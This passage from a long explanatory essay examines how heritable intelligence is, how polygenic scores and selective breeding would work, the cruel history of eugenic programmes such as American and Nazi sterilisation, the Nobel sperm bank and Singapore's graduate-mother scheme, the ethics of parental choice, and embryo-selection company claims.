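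Geography also affects heritability estimates. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, reports that whole-genome estimates for education and fluid intelligence fell from 48 to 61 percent to 40 to 43 percent after a correction for ancestry, then to 32 to 34 percent after a fine-grained correction for birthplace. The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height. If people from one district share both some ancestry and a good school, an uncorrected analysis attributes the school's effect to their genes. But the correction could also remove real genetic differences if able people tend to move to the same places. According to the post, nobody knows whether it removes too much or too little.

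Comparisons within families avoid most of this problem. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but by chance some pairs share more than others. *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes* (Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so one pair might share 46 percent and another 54. This variation doesn't depend on the family's wealth or district. If the pairs who share more DNA also have more similar scores, genes are probably the reason. But the differences are so small that the method needs enormous samples.

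Markel and colleagues studied about 80,000 pairs and found sizeable genetic influence on cognitive performance and clear effects of the family environment on education. According to The Infinitesimal, their heritability estimate for education was only 7.6 percent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, so the true value could be anything from zero to about 26 percent. A larger study, *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, did not cover cognitive ability. Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* that many within-family designs assume siblings do not affect each other.

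Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* notes that both sides of the dispute over twin studies think the whole-genome study has proved them right. The Infinitesimal, which distrusts twin studies, argues that they roughly double the true heritability, because averaged over many traits they give 0.5 to 0.6, while whole-genome and within-family methods give about 0.3. This is a strong argument about the average trait, but most of the traits in that average are physical, and we still lack a precise within-family estimate for IQ. A heritability for IQ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 seems defensible, so 0.5 is usable but may be too high.

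### How a polygenic score works

Cattle breeders can select animals by their DNA instead of their performance. A human programme could try the same with a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers build a polygenic score in four steps.

1. They collect DNA and test scores from a large number of people. For each variant, they count how many copies of one version each person has (0, 1 or 2) and fit a straight line through the scores. The slope, b, estimates how many points each copy adds.
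2. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so one variant that really affects the trait makes all its neighbours look as if they do. A statistical program divides the effect among them and shrinks the least certain estimates towards zero.
3. For a new person with x₁ copies of the first variant, x₂ of the second and so on, the score is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ and so on through all the variants.
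4. They calculate scores for people who were not in the original sample and measure R², the share of the variation in the trait that the score predicts.

The first step needs a large sample because each effect is small. In the toy model with 2,500 variants, each variant accounts for 0.045 of a total variance of 225, or 0.02 percent. Researchers test millions of variants, so they have to set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms. With 150,000 people, they would still have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting such a variant. The toy model's 0.02 percent is realistic, since the common variants that Wainschtein and colleagues detected each explained 0.023 percent of the variance, averaged over 34 traits.

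Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts the accuracy of current scores at about 10 percent of the variation in a trait on average. We can put this into the breeder's formula. The accuracy r is √(R²/h²), and σ_A is √h² × σ. When we multiply them, the heritability cancels:

gain = i × r × σ_A = i × √R² × σ

With an R² of 0.10, choosing the top 10 percent by score gives 1.755 × 0.316 × 15, or 8.3 IQ points, compared with 13.2 for choosing by IQ test. But this assumes that the score measures only the effects of a person's own genes.

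### Why scores predict less between siblings

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested that assumption on 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins aged 7 to 25. According to a forum summary of the article, about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families and disappeared when the researchers compared twins in the same family. Scores for height and body mass lost much less.

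One cause is that parents' genes also affect their children through the home. Suppose that a variant makes parents read to their children more. A child benefits even without inheriting the variant, but children who have it are more likely to have parents who have it too. Let x be the child's number of copies, and m and f the mother's and father's. If each of the child's own copies adds δ points and each of the parents' copies adds η, then

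child's score = δx + η(m + f) + everything else

Under random mating, each extra copy of a variant in a child goes with an average of one extra copy in the two parents combined. A study of unrelated people therefore gives a slope of δ + η, where δ is the effect of the child's own copy and η is the effect of a parent's copy. Siblings have the same parents, so η contributes equally to both and the difference between them depends only on δ. If δ is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the study of unrelated people overstates the effect of the child's own copy by half.

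For a breeding programme, η is not necessarily an error, because chosen parents who raise their own children give them a better home as well as their genes. If the chosen parents are only sperm donors, the children get δ alone.

Assortative mating, the tendency of people to marry others like themselves, has a similar effect. If well-educated people marry each other, a child who inherits a helpful variant from one parent tends to inherit other helpful variants from the other. The study's estimate for each variant then includes some of the effect of the rest. The bias can be large. Wainschtein and colleagues used one method that put the heritability of education at 0.464, and correcting for assortative mating reduced this to 0.353. The geographical differences that inflate heritability estimates also bias the scores, and they too mostly disappear in comparisons between siblings.

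Scores are even less accurate in populations unlike the one that supplied the data. Most of the variants in a score are only markers that sit near the variants that affect the trait. The links between markers and causal variants vary with ancestry, so a marker that works well in Europeans may be useless in other populations. Porneso notes that most of the data come from Europeans and that predictions for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry are noisier, even with models that correct for ancestry.

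### What slows a long programme

Even with perfect measurement, the gain would shrink after the first generation, because the chosen parents vary less genetically than the population does. Without selection, half of the genetic variance among children comes from differences between their parents' averages, and half from the random shuffling of genes within each family. Selection reduces only the first half. In the top-10-percent programme, the genetic variance is about 66 among the chosen parents, compared with 112.5 in the whole population. Among their children it is half of 66 plus half of 112.5, or about 89. The second generation therefore gains 11.0 points, down from 13.2 in the first, and the gain settles at about 10.5 from the fourth generation.

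Animal breeders call this the Bulmer effect. It reduces the gain by a fifth but does not get much worse, because the shuffling keeps supplying new combinations. Selection also permanently uses up variation by making the favourable versions more common, but with thousands of variants this is very slow. Ten generations of the programme would add about 108 points. In the toy model, this would raise the frequency of the favourable versions from 50 percent to about 57 percent, which removes only 2 percent of the variance they supply.

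A small breeding group loses variation by chance much faster, as Mery's flies probably did. With N parents who contribute equally, half of them men and half women, the expected loss is 1/(2N) of the genetic variance each generation. For unequal numbers of men and women, breeders replace N with an effective number:

N_e = 4 × men × women / (men + women)

If the sperm-donor programme ran in a town with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and ten donors fathered all the children, the effective population size (N_e) would be just under 40. The town would lose genetic variance about as fast as one with only 40 parents, at roughly 1.25 percent per generation, or 12 percent over ten generations. Within two generations, many young people would also be half-siblings or cousins without knowing it. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful recessive variant. A national programme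 with thousands of donors would largely avoid both problems.

Side effects are harder to avoid, because many variants affect more than one trait. Of the roughly 11,000 variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to at least one of their 34 traits, about 8 percent affected two or more, and a single variant in the gene SLC39A8 affected 14. The true share is probably higher, since their study could detect only the larger effects. Breeders predict the side effect on another trait, in standard deviations, as

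i × h_IQ × h_other × r_G

Here h is the square root of each trait's heritability, and r_G, the genetic correlation, measures how far the same variants push both traits in the same direction. Suppose that r_G between IQ and some measure of health is −0.1, and that both heritabilities are 0.5. Choosing the top tenth by IQ as parents would lower health by 0.09 standard deviations in one generation, and by about 0.7 over ten. A long programme of selection could therefore do serious harm even if the correlation were too weak to notice in daily life, as the short-lived flies and less fertile guppies suggest. The correlation could also be positive, in which case health would improve. Breeders can prevent the harm by selecting on both traits at once, but they give up some of the gain in IQ.

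The effects of genetic variants may also change as society changes. Porneso thinks a genetic score for educational achievement based on sixteenth-century women would predict nothing today. Changes within one generation can matter too. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* estimated the genetic correlation between parents' and children's education at 0.60. If heritability is the same in both generations, choosing parents by their education would produce roughly 60 percent of the genetic gain in their children's education that we would expect if the correlation were 1.

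IQ may be more stable than education, which depends on how schools and universities admit people. Among the British children above, the genetic correlations between IQ at different ages were indistinguishable from 1, but those were the same children growing up in the same period. A programme lasting centuries would have to keep remeasuring the effects of its variants in people who had lived under the new conditions.

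### How much room is there above the present range?

In the ten-generation example, the average person would score above 200 but still have only 57 percent of the favourable copies. The physicist Stephen Hsu used this kind of arithmetic to argue in 2014 that a person with the favourable version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of over 1,000, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything in that range. Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns, so they put the limit between 100 and 300 points above the present average.

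The size of the headroom depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. Let n be the number of variants, p the frequency of the favourable version and q = 1 − p. The average person lacks 2nq favourable copies. If each adds a points, the best possible genome is 2nqa points above average, while the genetic standard deviation is a√(2npq). Dividing one by the other gives the headroom in genetic standard deviations:

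headroom = √(2nq/p)

| Variants | Frequency of the favourable version | Headroom in genetic standard deviations | Headroom in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 50 percent | 71 | 750 |
| 10,000 | 50 percent | 141 | 1,500 |
| 2,500 | 99 percent | 7 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 99 percent | 14 | 150 |

All four rows have the same genetic variance, so they would look alike in a twin study. In the last two, most differences come from rare harmful mutations, so the average person already has nearly all the good versions and selection mainly removes damage. Real populations are a mixture, and Wainschtein and colleagues attribute about 43 percent of the whole-genome heritability of education to variants with a frequency below 1 percent. Rare variants are also far more numerous than common ones, which increases the headroom again.

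Every row is based on the assumption that genetic effects keep adding up. They seem to do so, at least roughly, within the present range. The Infinitesimal reports that a purely additive model fitted the data on relatives well across the traits that Wainschtein and colleagues studied. But in the toy model, almost everyone alive is within five genetic standard deviations, or about 177 copies, of the average. The perfect genome has 2,500 more copies than average, which is about fourteen times as far from the average.

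A curve that flattens would be hard to tell from a straight line in the range we can observe. Suppose that g is the number of points above average predicted by simple addition, and that the true advantage is

200 × (1 − e^(−g/200))

A person with a g of 20 would really be 19 points above average, and most studies would miss that one-point difference. At a g of 50, the true figure would be 44, and at 750 it would be 195. This curve is invented, but it shows that we can't tell from even very good data on living people what would happen at the extreme.

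We could check whether many small genetic effects still add up at the top of the present range by looking at the siblings of high scorers. If they do, and heritability is 0.5, the siblings of people who score 145 should average about 111. If a new mutation of large effect produced the high score, the siblings would lack it and average closer to 100. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* develops this kind of test for traits in general. The test can show whether many small effects explain today's highest scores, but it can't be applied to scores above the present range.

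Evidence from farming suggests that selection could raise intelligence considerably. Agronomists at the University of Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896 and raised its oil content from about 5 percent to more than 20, far outside the original range. Modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as birds of a 1950s strain on the same feed. They are also prone to lameness and heart failure, because their legs and hearts have not kept up with their muscles. A brain has many parts that have to work together, so selecting for intelligence may be more like selecting chickens for meat than selecting maize for oil. On this evidence, a shift of several standard deviations seems plausible, but the prediction of an IQ of 1,000 rests on little more than linear extrapolation.

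### Why evolution has not already done it

As with learning in wild flies, we can ask why natural selection has not already made people more intelligent. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing any enhancement by asking, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Without a good answer, they think we should suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, and each applies to intelligence to some extent.

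A genetic variant that raises intelligence might be harmless now even if it was too dangerous 50,000 years ago. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in a newborn. A brain that needed more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, and a baby with a larger head might not fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have made both problems less serious.

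The traits we want may also differ from those evolution favours. Natural selection selects for traits that lead people to leave more descendants, whether or not those traits make them good at mathematics. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, which might be an example. But they warn that if we think a trait is good for us but bad for fertility or survival, we should be able to say how it does the harm, since the harm might be a disease we would want to avoid.

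The third kind of answer is that evolution itself has limits, including its speed. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to rise from a frequency of 0.01 percent to 50 percent. (They call the mutation recessive, but the figure fits a mutation where each copy helps. A recessive one would take far longer, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.) Variants that affect polygenic traits can have advantages this small. A variant that adds 0.3 IQ points moves a person by 0.02 standard deviations, so even if a whole standard deviation of intelligence led to 5 percent more surviving children, the variant's advantage would be only 0.1 percent. Helpful variants of this size could easily have appeared and still be rare.

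Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, or where one gene does both good and harm. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of a variant of the apolipoprotein E gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. Selective breeding would often get stuck in the same places, because it too can only choose among the gene combinations that parents happen to produce. For example, where malaria is common, people do best with one copy of the sickle-cell variant and badly with two, but if both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children will inherit two.

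These answers make moderate gains look feasible, but a breeder can't use them to identify which variants are safe. A polygenic score might include three variants that each add 0.3 points, one of them rare because it is new, another because it once required too much food, and a third because it causes disease late in life. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend using their test to supplement clinical trials, but a trial of a variant that might shorten life would take most of a lifetime.

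## Social limits and the record of attempts

The forecasts of 6 or 13 points a generation assume that someone decides who may have children and that everyone else obeys. Governments and private enthusiasts have tried for over a century to influence who reproduces, sometimes with great cruelty. None of their programmes selected strongly enough, or for long enough, to noticeably affect average intelligence.

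### What a breeder of people would have to control

A dairy farmer can breed from the best few bulls and slaughter the rest. To gain 6 points a generation in people, a government would have to stop the lower-scoring half of the population from having children. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 25 million people. Most of them would want children, so the government would need compulsory contraception, sterilisation or abortion. The United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives adults the right to marry and found a family, and no democracy is likely to persuade half its voters to give that up. Sperm donation would let every couple raise children, but gaining 10 points a generation this way would require 99 men in 100 to have no genetic children.

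The programme would also have to last 140 years to cover five generations, so its founders would be dead before the third generation grew up. Officials would have to apply the selection rule again in each generation, because siblings differ genetically and half of each new generation would fall below the new average. Many children of chosen parents would not be allowed to have children themselves, so support would probably weaken even among the families the programme had favoured.

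The Oneida Community, a religious commune in New York State, probably came closest to a voluntary programme of this kind. For ten years from 1869, the commune decided which couples could have a child, mainly by their spiritual qualities, and 58 children were born as a result. Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, fled to Canada in 1879 to avoid prosecution, and the commune soon broke up.

### Galton and the sterilisation laws

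The English scientist Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", proposed breeding for talent in an 1865 magazine article, *Hereditary Talent and Character*. He imagined a state that examined its young people every year, chose ten outstanding men and suitable brides for them, and offered each couple £5,000 and the cost of raising their children. No government tried the scheme, which included no prohibitions.

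Governments found it easier to stop powerless people from having children than to persuade talented people to have more. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, on the ground that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had done normally at school. Her foster parents had sent her away when she became pregnant, and she said their nephew had raped her. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in all, and Buck's case suggests that officials sometimes chose people because they were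 poor or disgraced, while believing they were choosing them for low intelligence.

Germany went much further. The Nazi government's sterilisation law of July 1933 covered nine conditions, including "feeblemindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and chronic alcoholism. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Biological State* estimates that "hereditary health courts" ordered the sterilisation of 400,000 Germans, and that the operation killed hundreds of women. Figures published by the University of Oregon put the total at about 375,000, most of them before the war. Doctors and officials denounced 388,400 people in 1934 and 1935 alone. About two thirds of these cases reached a court, and the courts ordered sterilisation in nearly all of them. Between 1934 and 1936, over half the orders were for "congenital feeblemindedness" and about a quarter were for schizophrenia.

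The regime then turned to killing. The Holocaust Memorial Day Trust puts the number of disabled people whom it murdered at close to 250,000.

The Nazi regime aimed to promote its ideal of a "Nordic race" rather than to raise intelligence. It gave medals to "racially fit" mothers of large families and expelled Jewish scholars from universities and research institutes. A government that can control reproduction on this scale can also choose which trait to select for, and it need not choose intelligence. Finland, Norway and Sweden passed sterilisation laws in the same period but sterilised far fewer people than Germany did. Catholic opposition blocked a similar law in Britain.

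### Donated sperm and rewards for graduates

The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, thought that sperm donation could achieve far more than sterilisation without forcing anyone. In *Out of the Night* (1935) he suggested that women would gladly bear the children of great men, and that within a century or two most people might have the inborn qualities of Newton, Beethoven, Lenin or Marx. He sent the plan to Stalin, who disliked it, and Muller left the Soviet Union soon afterwards. When he revived the idea in the United States around 1960, he dropped Lenin and Marx from his examples. Muller's choice of ideal fathers changed this much in 25 years, so a committee could hardly be expected to keep the same goal for 140 years.

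Robert Klark Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof spectacle lenses, put a version of Muller's plan into practice. According to the San Diego Reader's *Where'd you get those genes*, he had argued in a 1970 book that revolutions happen when "inferior stock" outbreeds the ruling classes. In 1980 he opened the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank in Escondido, California. He sought donations from Nobel laureates and other high achievers, and Smithsonian magazine's *The “Nobel Prize Sperm Bank” Was Racist* points out that he wanted white donors. Only one laureate, the physicist William Shockley, said publicly that he had donated.

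The Repository closed in 1999, two years after Graham died. It produced 215 births according to IFLScience's *What happened to the children of the Nobel sperm bank*, or 219 according to the blog Waiting Room's *The Nobel Prize Sperm Bank*. That is about 11 a year, when the official estimate for all donor insemination in the United States was 30,000, as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *No US registry of egg and sperm donor births exists* (2015). The bank was fragile even while Graham was alive. One director, Paul Smith, left to start a rival bank and took most of the donors with him, according to the Donor Sibling Registry's *Repository for Germinal Choice*.

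Singapore tried incentives on a national scale. In a 1983 speech, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew complained that women with degrees were marrying late or not at all and having too few babies, which he thought would shrink the country's pool of talent. Under the Graduate Mothers' Scheme that followed, described on the website *Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, the government gave graduate mothers' children priority in school registration and offered less-educated mothers money for sterilisation. In the December 1984 general election, the ruling party's vote share fell by more than ten percentage points, which *Parliamentary General Election 1984* calls its biggest single drop and attributes largely to the scheme. Within months the government had withdrawn the school priority and the sterilisation payments, though it kept a state matchmaking service and a modified set of tax incentives.

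Singaporeans had already lived with considerable official interference in family size. Under an earlier campaign, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, hospital fees rose with each baby and third children had lower priority for schools. Fertility fell from 4.7 children per woman in 1965 to 2.1 in 1975, although rising incomes and education must have caused some of the decline. Voters seem to have tolerated pressure on everyone to have small families much better than a policy that ranked mothers by education. The government later returned to a milder form of preference among parents. AWARE's *Population Position Paper 1988* (1988), from a women's group formed after the controversy, includes a report that the government now thought most people could have three children, and wanted those "who can really afford it" to have more.

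### What these programmes could have achieved

We can estimate upper limits with the breeder's equation, again using a heritability of 0.5. The table makes the generous assumptions that everyone sterilised had an IQ of 70 and would otherwise have had a family of average size, although many had epilepsy or schizophrenia, or were simply poor. The population and birth figures are approximate.

| Programme | Assumption | Rise in the average, in IQ points |
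| --- | --- | --- |
| Galton's endowed marriages | 40 children a year, averaging 125, among 750,000 births | 0.001 |
| American sterilisation | 60,000 people, all in one generation of 100 million | 0.01 |
| German sterilisation | 400,000 people in a population of 67 million | 0.09 |
| Repository for Germinal Choice | 215 children, averaging 110, among 75 million births | 0.00003 |
| Singapore's scheme, kept up for a generation | Graduates are 5 percent of mothers, average 115, marry men like themselves and have 2.5 children instead of 2 | 0.09 |

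None of the five attempts reaches a tenth of an IQ point. The Flynn effect (the rise in scores on a fixed test) added that much about every four months at its twentieth-century rate. The German programme was run by a dictatorship with the cooperation of most of the country's well-known geneticists and psychiatrists, yet its hundreds of thousands of sterilisations covered only 0.6 percent of the population. Its failure to raise intelligence is therefore no evidence that intelligence resists selection.

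### Ordinary fertility can push the other way

A population also changes genetically without anyone trying to change it if people with certain variants have more children than others. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, measured this in Iceland, which has an almost complete genealogy. They built a polygenic score for education from studies of 278,948 people outside the country, then compared the scores of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 with how many children they had.

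Women who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer. The women averaged 2.84 children, so when they are weighted by number of children, the average mother's score is 0.084 / 2.84, or 0.030 standard deviations, below the average woman's. A mother passes on half her genes, so this lowers the next generation's average score by 0.015. The same calculation for men gives 0.010. The total is 0.025 standard deviations a generation, or about 0.009 a decade. It rises to 0.010 a decade after allowing for high scorers having their children later, and so having fewer generations per century.

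As a check, Kong and colleagues tracked the average score by year of birth. Among people born since 1940 it fell by 0.012 a decade, which agrees fairly well with their estimate. They left out older people because high scorers live longer, so they were more likely to have survived to give a DNA sample. The difference in family size came almost entirely from children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. The difference remained when they compared people with equal education, so time spent at university can't be the whole explanation.

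In a smaller sample with IQ tests, one standard deviation of the score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline was only 0.038 points a decade. But the score explained just 3.74 percent of the variation in education. Kong and colleagues estimated that if a complete score explained 30 percent, and its missing part behaved like the measured part, the loss would be about 8 times larger (30 / 3.74), or 0.30 points a decade. I'd put more weight on the smaller figure because they measured it, though the true loss is probably larger. The 3.8 points may also include some effect of growing up with well-educated parents, in which case the purely genetic loss would be smaller than 0.30.

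Later studies mostly found selection in the same direction in other countries. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people and found that scores that predict more education and higher earnings also predict fewer children. The effects were small and concentrated among poorer people, and they reversed among older parents. They propose that people who can earn more can better afford children, but also lose more income by taking time off to raise them. The lost income seems to matter more among poorer people and single parents, while among richer people the two effects roughly cancel.

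In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) looked at the numbers of siblings, children and grandchildren of 8,827 white participants in a long-running US survey. The pattern was similar in all three generations. After correcting for error in the scores, they estimated the loss at about 0.59 IQ points a generation, or 0.2 a decade, but added that this "can only be considered a guess".

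The Norwegian evidence points the other way, at least for men. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, used military test scores for most of the 953,692 men born in Norway between 1950 and 1981. Higher-scoring men started families later but ended up with more children, mainly because so many of the lowest scorers had none. Weighting the men born up to 1971 by their number of children raises their average IQ by about 0.5 points. Fathers supply half the genes and heritability is perhaps one half, so this would raise the next generation's average by only about 0.12 points. Selection among women, who rarely took the military test, could easily cancel that gain. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women,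 and lists several Nordic studies with the same result.

So the drift is small, its direction may vary from place to place, and it depends on wages, contraception and the age at which people start families. It still matters for a voluntary programme, because the family-size policy described earlier, with 2.2 children in the upper half and 1.8 in the lower, gains only 0.6 points a generation. If the American guess is right, that policy would do no more than keep average intelligence where it is.

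### Scores rose much faster without breeding

Kong and colleagues point out that the Flynn effect raised IQ scores ten times as fast as the genetic loss would have lowered them, even by their larger estimate. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide rise from 1909 to 2013 at about 30 points. A programme that let only the top half reproduce would need at least five generations, or 140 years, to match that.

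Scores have since stopped rising in some countries and have fallen in others, including Denmark and Finland. Some people have blamed this on less intelligent people having more children, but *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested that explanation with Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. If it were the only cause of the fall, younger brothers should score no worse than older ones, because brothers have the same parents. Yet the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg summarize this work in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*. They call any genetic effect in the period negligible, though they don't know which environmental causes were responsible. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* discusses one suggestion, that better nutrition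 and medical care have already produced most of the gains they can.

It is not clear how much of the earlier rise was in intelligence itself. Psychologists use *g* for the general ability that different mental tests all partly measure. *To g or Not to g?* examined American children tested between 1957 and 1999, and found that the subtests with the largest gains were not consistently the ones that best reflect *g*. Some of the 30 points may therefore come from familiarity with the kinds of puzzle in the tests. Even if only 10 of the points were a real gain in intelligence, that gain would be more than a hundred times as large as any in the table of programmes.

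### The moral objections and the case for parental choice

Critics of eugenics object first to the coercion. Whether to have children, and with whom, is among the most personal decisions people make. A breeding programme takes that decision away from the people who have least to gain, since those it excludes will have no descendants to benefit from the higher average intelligence.

The programmes' harm went beyond the sterilisation itself. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes Gerda D., a shopworker whom doctors sterilised after a disputed diagnosis of schizophrenia. The authorities later forbade her to marry because she was sterile. Disability campaigners argue that a policy of preventing people like them from being born insults those already alive, whatever method it uses. Another problem is who decides what makes a good human being. Muller's list of great men reflected his politics,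 and Graham's reflected his views on race. An IQ test is less arbitrary, but it doesn't measure kindness or much else that people value in their children.

Some philosophers accept most of this and still defend selection by parents. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Nicholas Agar argues that the old programmes were wrong because the state imposed a single ideal on everyone, whereas parents who choose by their own values don't impose one. Julian Savulescu went further in 2001, arguing that parents have a moral reason to select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, although nobody should force them to.

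This answers the objection about coercion if parents really are free to refuse. The worry about narrow ideals is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that parents who all want the best start for their child would tend to choose whatever their society rewards, so a single ideal could return without any official imposing it. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee warned in 2015 of new discrimination against families who couldn't afford enhancement or didn't want it. Michael Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* that choosing children's traits erodes parents' willingness to accept the child they get. Much depends on how varied parents' choices would be, which we can't judge from the Repository's 215 births because there are too few.

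Selection also loses most of its effect when it is voluntary. If a fraction f of births come from couples who take part, and their children gain G points, the population's average rises by f × G. The 30,000 donor births a year in the 1980s were about 0.8 percent of American births. If all those donors had come from the top 1 percent of scorers, the children would have gained about 10 points and the national average would have risen by about 0.08. About one birth in seventeen would have to come from such a donor to offset the drift that Hugh-Jones and Edwards guess at.

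Real parents would select less strongly than this, because they also want other things. Many couples who use a donor want one who looks like the husband or has no family history of disease. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of Graham's customers valued having a say in how they had a child. The programme also doesn't require participants to have larger families or those who decline to have smaller ones, so it loses the selection that comes from differences in family size.

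The gains don't build up within a family either, unless each generation repeats the choice. A donor's child with a genetic advantage of 10 points will usually marry someone with no such advantage, and their children will average 5 points above the mean. If those children also marry outside the programme, the couple's grandchildren will average 2.5 points above the mean.

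## Embryo selection and other ways to shorten the generation

Embryo selection means choosing among the children two parents could have, whereas using a sperm donor replaces one of the parents. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb, so someone already has to choose which one. Embryologists normally pick the embryo that looks healthiest under a microscope. They can also take a few cells from each embryo, have a company read the DNA, and rank the embryos by polygenic score.

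Embryo selection avoids much of what made human breeding slow and cruel. A couple with ten embryos has ten candidates but raises only one child, and nobody else has to stay childless. If scientists could also turn the cells of a chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, they could produce the next generation without waiting for anyone to grow up. This is the best argument that the slowness comes from the traditional method of breeding rather than from human biology. If it is right, selection might raise human intelligence almost as fast as it improved learning in Mery and Kawecki's flies.

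### How much one choice adds

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = expected best of n × accuracy between siblings × spread among siblings

The last term is smaller than the population's standard deviation of 15 points because siblings resemble each other. If their IQs correlate at 0.5, half of the total variance of 225 lies within families, and the standard deviation among siblings is √112.5, or 10.6 points. Accuracy is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, which is the square root of the share of sibling variance that the score predicts. That share is about 19 percent according to the best current claims, which gives an accuracy of 0.44. The first term comes from the normal curve, where the best of 5 random draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 averages 1.54.

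Multiplying the three gives 5.4 IQ points for the best of 5 embryos and 7.1 for the best of 10. The second figure is slightly more than the 6 points from a programme that lets only the top half of the population reproduce.

In their 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed a much better score. They simulated couples whose embryos' predicted IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That is the whole genetic spread among siblings if heritability is 0.5, so in effect they assumed the score captured every additive effect. The table compares their assumption with the current claims and with a score that predicts 4 percent of sibling variance, roughly the state of the art in 2019.

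| Embryos to choose from | 2019 score (4 percent) | Current claims (19 percent) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 7.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.3 points | 11.6 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 6.9 points | 15.0 points | 24.3 points |

Each additional embryo helps less than the last, because it has to beat the best so far. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only doubles the gain. The gain rises in proportion to the accuracy of the score used to choose an embryo, so companies compete mainly on their scores.

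In 2019, Karavani and colleagues published the first careful estimate using real polygenic scores, a gain of about 2.5 IQ points for a typical treatment with five usable embryos. They also checked the theory against real families with many children. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on The Infinitesimal, summarises their work and calls the usefulness of such selection "limited". It mentions that the same person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points between tests taken 30 days apart. This comparison fairly conveys how small 2.5 points is for one child, but a genetic gain would still raise the average across many children, where test-day luck averages out.

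### What the companies claim

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, launched a new set of scores in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence score "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the company's technical paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. That gap overstates the benefit of selection, because few parents would otherwise have chosen the lowest-scoring embryo. The paper's estimate of the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five, which agrees with the formula. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the company's online calculator also shows the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos.

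The 7-point estimate depends on the 19 percent figure. The Infinitesimal's post argues that no score based on common variants could predict more than about 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families, and that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain at most 6 points. The 14 and 19 percent figures conflict less than they seem to, because only the 19 percent is adjusted for the unreliability of the test. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, using the database's two-minute reasoning test.

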